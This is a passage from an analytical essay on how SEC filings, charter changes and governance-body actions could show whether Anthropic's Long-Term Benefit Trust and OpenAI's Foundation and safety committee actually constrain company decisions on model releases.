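| Benefit statement | Due from OpenAI by October 2027 and from Anthropic by November 2028 | The standards that each board sets for itself |
| OpenAI's public S-1 | At least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors | Votes of each share class, powers of the Foundation and its committee |
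| The Foundation's tax return (Form 990) | Yearly, often as late as November | The wording of the mission, directors, number of staff |

The current report (Form 8-K) is the most useful of these filings for a sudden event. When a new director joins between shareholder meetings, the company must describe any arrangement under which someone else selected that person. This should make the Trust's choices easier to identify than they were in April 2026, when Anthropic had no such duty.

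A company must disclose more when a director resigns in protest. If a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows this, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. A director elected by the Trust could therefore get a safety warning to every investor within a week by resigning and explaining why in a letter.

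Trustees have no such channel, because the rule covers directors and the trustees sit outside the board. Anthropic could accept a trustee's angry resignation without filing a current report, unless the departure affected something else it had to disclose. The public would then depend on the trustee to speak up. The same is true of Foundation directors who have no seat on OpenAI Group's board, such as Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, even after OpenAI lists.

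Charter changes should be hard to hide. A company that wants shareholders to approve one must normally file a preliminary proxy statement at least ten days before it sends out the final version. If Anthropic's charter lets shareholders act in writing, the board could propose an amendment that needs only a general majority, and the founders could approve it without a meeting. Other shareholders would learn about it from an information statement. Changes to the trust agreement are also worth checking for, since some of the powers over the Trust may be in that contract instead of the charter.

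Annual reports are most useful when compared with earlier filings. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. If a later report dropped that warning or added that the company expected safety delays to be rare, the change might reveal a shift in policy before it was visible in any model. Companies also reword their warnings on lawyers' advice, so a small edit may not reflect a change in policy.

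Details about the board should be public by the end of April 2027, because a company that hasn't sent out a proxy statement by then must add them to its annual report. The details would show whether the Trust had filled its fourth seat and who sat on the nominating committee.

Form 4 filings show the financial interests of the people who make decisions. In *SEC Form 4*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao (2026), reported exercising stock options on 27 November to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each, then selling them at an average of about $90.60, for roughly $75 million. He kept about 2 million shares and options on more than 11 million others, so he still has a large financial interest in the share price.

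Three days after Rao sold his shares, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model. The share price rose, so he would have made more by waiting. The form reporting the sale doesn't give his reasons, and one trade is weak evidence. But the same kind of form can show how much stock Chris Liddell, who sits on the board's safety committee, owns. If several directors sold shares shortly before announcing a costly delay, investors and regulators would have good reason to ask when each director learned about it.

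None of these forms specifically requires a company to report that it decided not to release a model. SEC rules more reliably require companies to report who holds power than how those people use it. A company would have to disclose a veto in a filing only if it was important to investors for another reason, such as a large loss of expected revenue. For most safety decisions, outsiders will still depend on company statements, leaks and testimony.

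### What OpenAI's prospectus should settle

OpenAI's public S-1 could resolve several open questions, including what voting rights its Class B shares carry and how broadly the company interprets "safety and security", the area in which its directors may consider only the mission.

The risk section may also show whether the Safety and Security Committee has ordered delays that hurt revenue, since investors would want to know about them and OpenAI's lawyers might insist on mentioning them. The useful details would be the number of delays, their length and their cost. A general warning that the committee "may" delay a model would add nothing, since its power to do so is already public.

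OpenAI may not explain much beyond the document, because it will face rules that restrict what a company can say during an offering. When the Los Angeles Times asked Anthropic about its filing in October, the company declined to comment because of those rules. If OpenAI follows Anthropic's timetable, readers will have about two weeks between the public filing and the price range. They can save time by comparing the charter attached to the S-1 with the 2025 version, starting with the clauses on the mission and the Class N shares.

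OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of some charter changes, but it doesn't have to give the public advance notice. Until OpenAI lists its shares, outsiders might learn of a change only if they request the new charter from Delaware or if an official or journalist mentions it.

### If a good structure never has to act

Defenders of either company can object that managers seldom propose what a committee would refuse, so a good structure should produce few of the events in the table. The last row of the probability table covers this case. If a binding committee has only a 5 percent chance of acting in a given year, a year in which it does not act lowers the probability that the mission binds from 50 to only 49 percent.

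A lack of vetoes doesn't prove that a body is powerless, but it isn't evidence in the companies' favor either.

If the objection is right that managers hold back because they expect a refusal, the committee's powers must stay intact, since managers who could easily weaken them would have less reason to hold back. Outsiders can check this by looking for unexplained vacancies, new limits on the information members receive, and charter changes that make the committee easier to bypass. Such events would be evidence that the mission does not bind, even if the committee had never refused anything.

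Even managers who usually avoid proposing what a committee would reject will sometimes misjudge what it will accept, especially after a new chief executive arrives or the committee gets new members. A first refusal soon after such a change would be quite good evidence that the committee had refused nothing before because managers respected it.

### Seven people or a structure

Wise points out that any four of Anthropic's seven founders can carry a general vote, so a critic could conclude that every event at Anthropic tests those seven people. If the Trust's directors block a model and the founders accept the decision, the Trust may have restrained them, or they may have chosen not to fight.

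Doing the calculation with three explanations shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the structure binds the founders, that only their own convictions restrain them, and that nothing restrains them. The Trust's directors then object to a release, and the founders give way. The chances of this are again invented.

| Explanation | Chance of the event | Probability before | Probability after |
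|---|---|---|---|
| The structure binds | 0.30 | 33% | 58% |
| Only the founders' convictions restrain them | 0.20 | 33% | 38% |
| Nothing restrains them | 0.02 | 33% | 4% |

The event nearly rules out the idea that nothing restrains the founders, but it does much less to distinguish between the other two explanations. The critic is therefore right about most events that could happen at Anthropic while the founders are in charge.

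A few events would better show whether the Trust or the founders' own restraint keeps Anthropic to its mission. If the founders tried to override the Trust with employees' help and lost, their restraint could not explain the result. If the founders disagreed about a model, the Trust's directors might decide against the chief executive. A new chief executive from outside the founding group would also test the Trust, because that person's convictions would not have shaped the company.

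The clearest test would come after the founders' special share ended, but that would probably be too late to help predict what will happen to the models of 2027 or 2028.

A similar problem arises at OpenAI, where a decision not to release a model may reflect what the directors who sit on both boards already wanted. A committee order would be much more informative if the company's directors had opposed it than if both boards had supported it from the start.

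### Vetoes for money and silence from ignorance

A body other than management can still decide for commercial reasons. The Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its directors might stop a model because a scandal would hurt the company's value. That would also protect the public, but the directors would have made the same decision on financial grounds alone. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, so a similar decision by the Trust would be somewhat easier to interpret.

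What a committee does after stopping a model can help show whether it acted to protect sales or the mission. Suppose OpenAI's committee stops a model that deletes customers' files and helps people write malicious software. Engineers fix the first fault, which customers care about, but not the second, which mainly endangers other people. If the committee then approves the model, it was probably worried about sales, but if it keeps refusing while the company loses money, the mission is the better explanation.

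A governance body can also fail to act because it lacks information. If nobody told the Trust that a model had failed an important test, its inaction would not show whether the trustees had the courage to act. The mission would still have failed to bind, because it would not have changed the decision.

The reason the trustees failed to act affects what observers should expect next time. If they knew about the danger and did nothing, they would probably do the same again, so the Trust would need different members. If they never heard about it, they might act well once they had their own technical staff and a right to see test results.

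Sarah Kreps told the reporters that Silicon Valley leaders can work in echo chambers, where people sincerely believe their products help humanity and may not ask how to measure the benefit. A trustee who hears only from Anthropic's employees could receive every test result and still accept the company's view of which risks matter.

Outsiders would need to know what a body had learned, and when, to judge its silence. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish a list of the models each body reviewed, the date it received the test results and whether an outside expert had checked them, leaving out dangerous technical details. An observer could then see whether a committee had allowed the release after seeing the failed test or had never seen the test.
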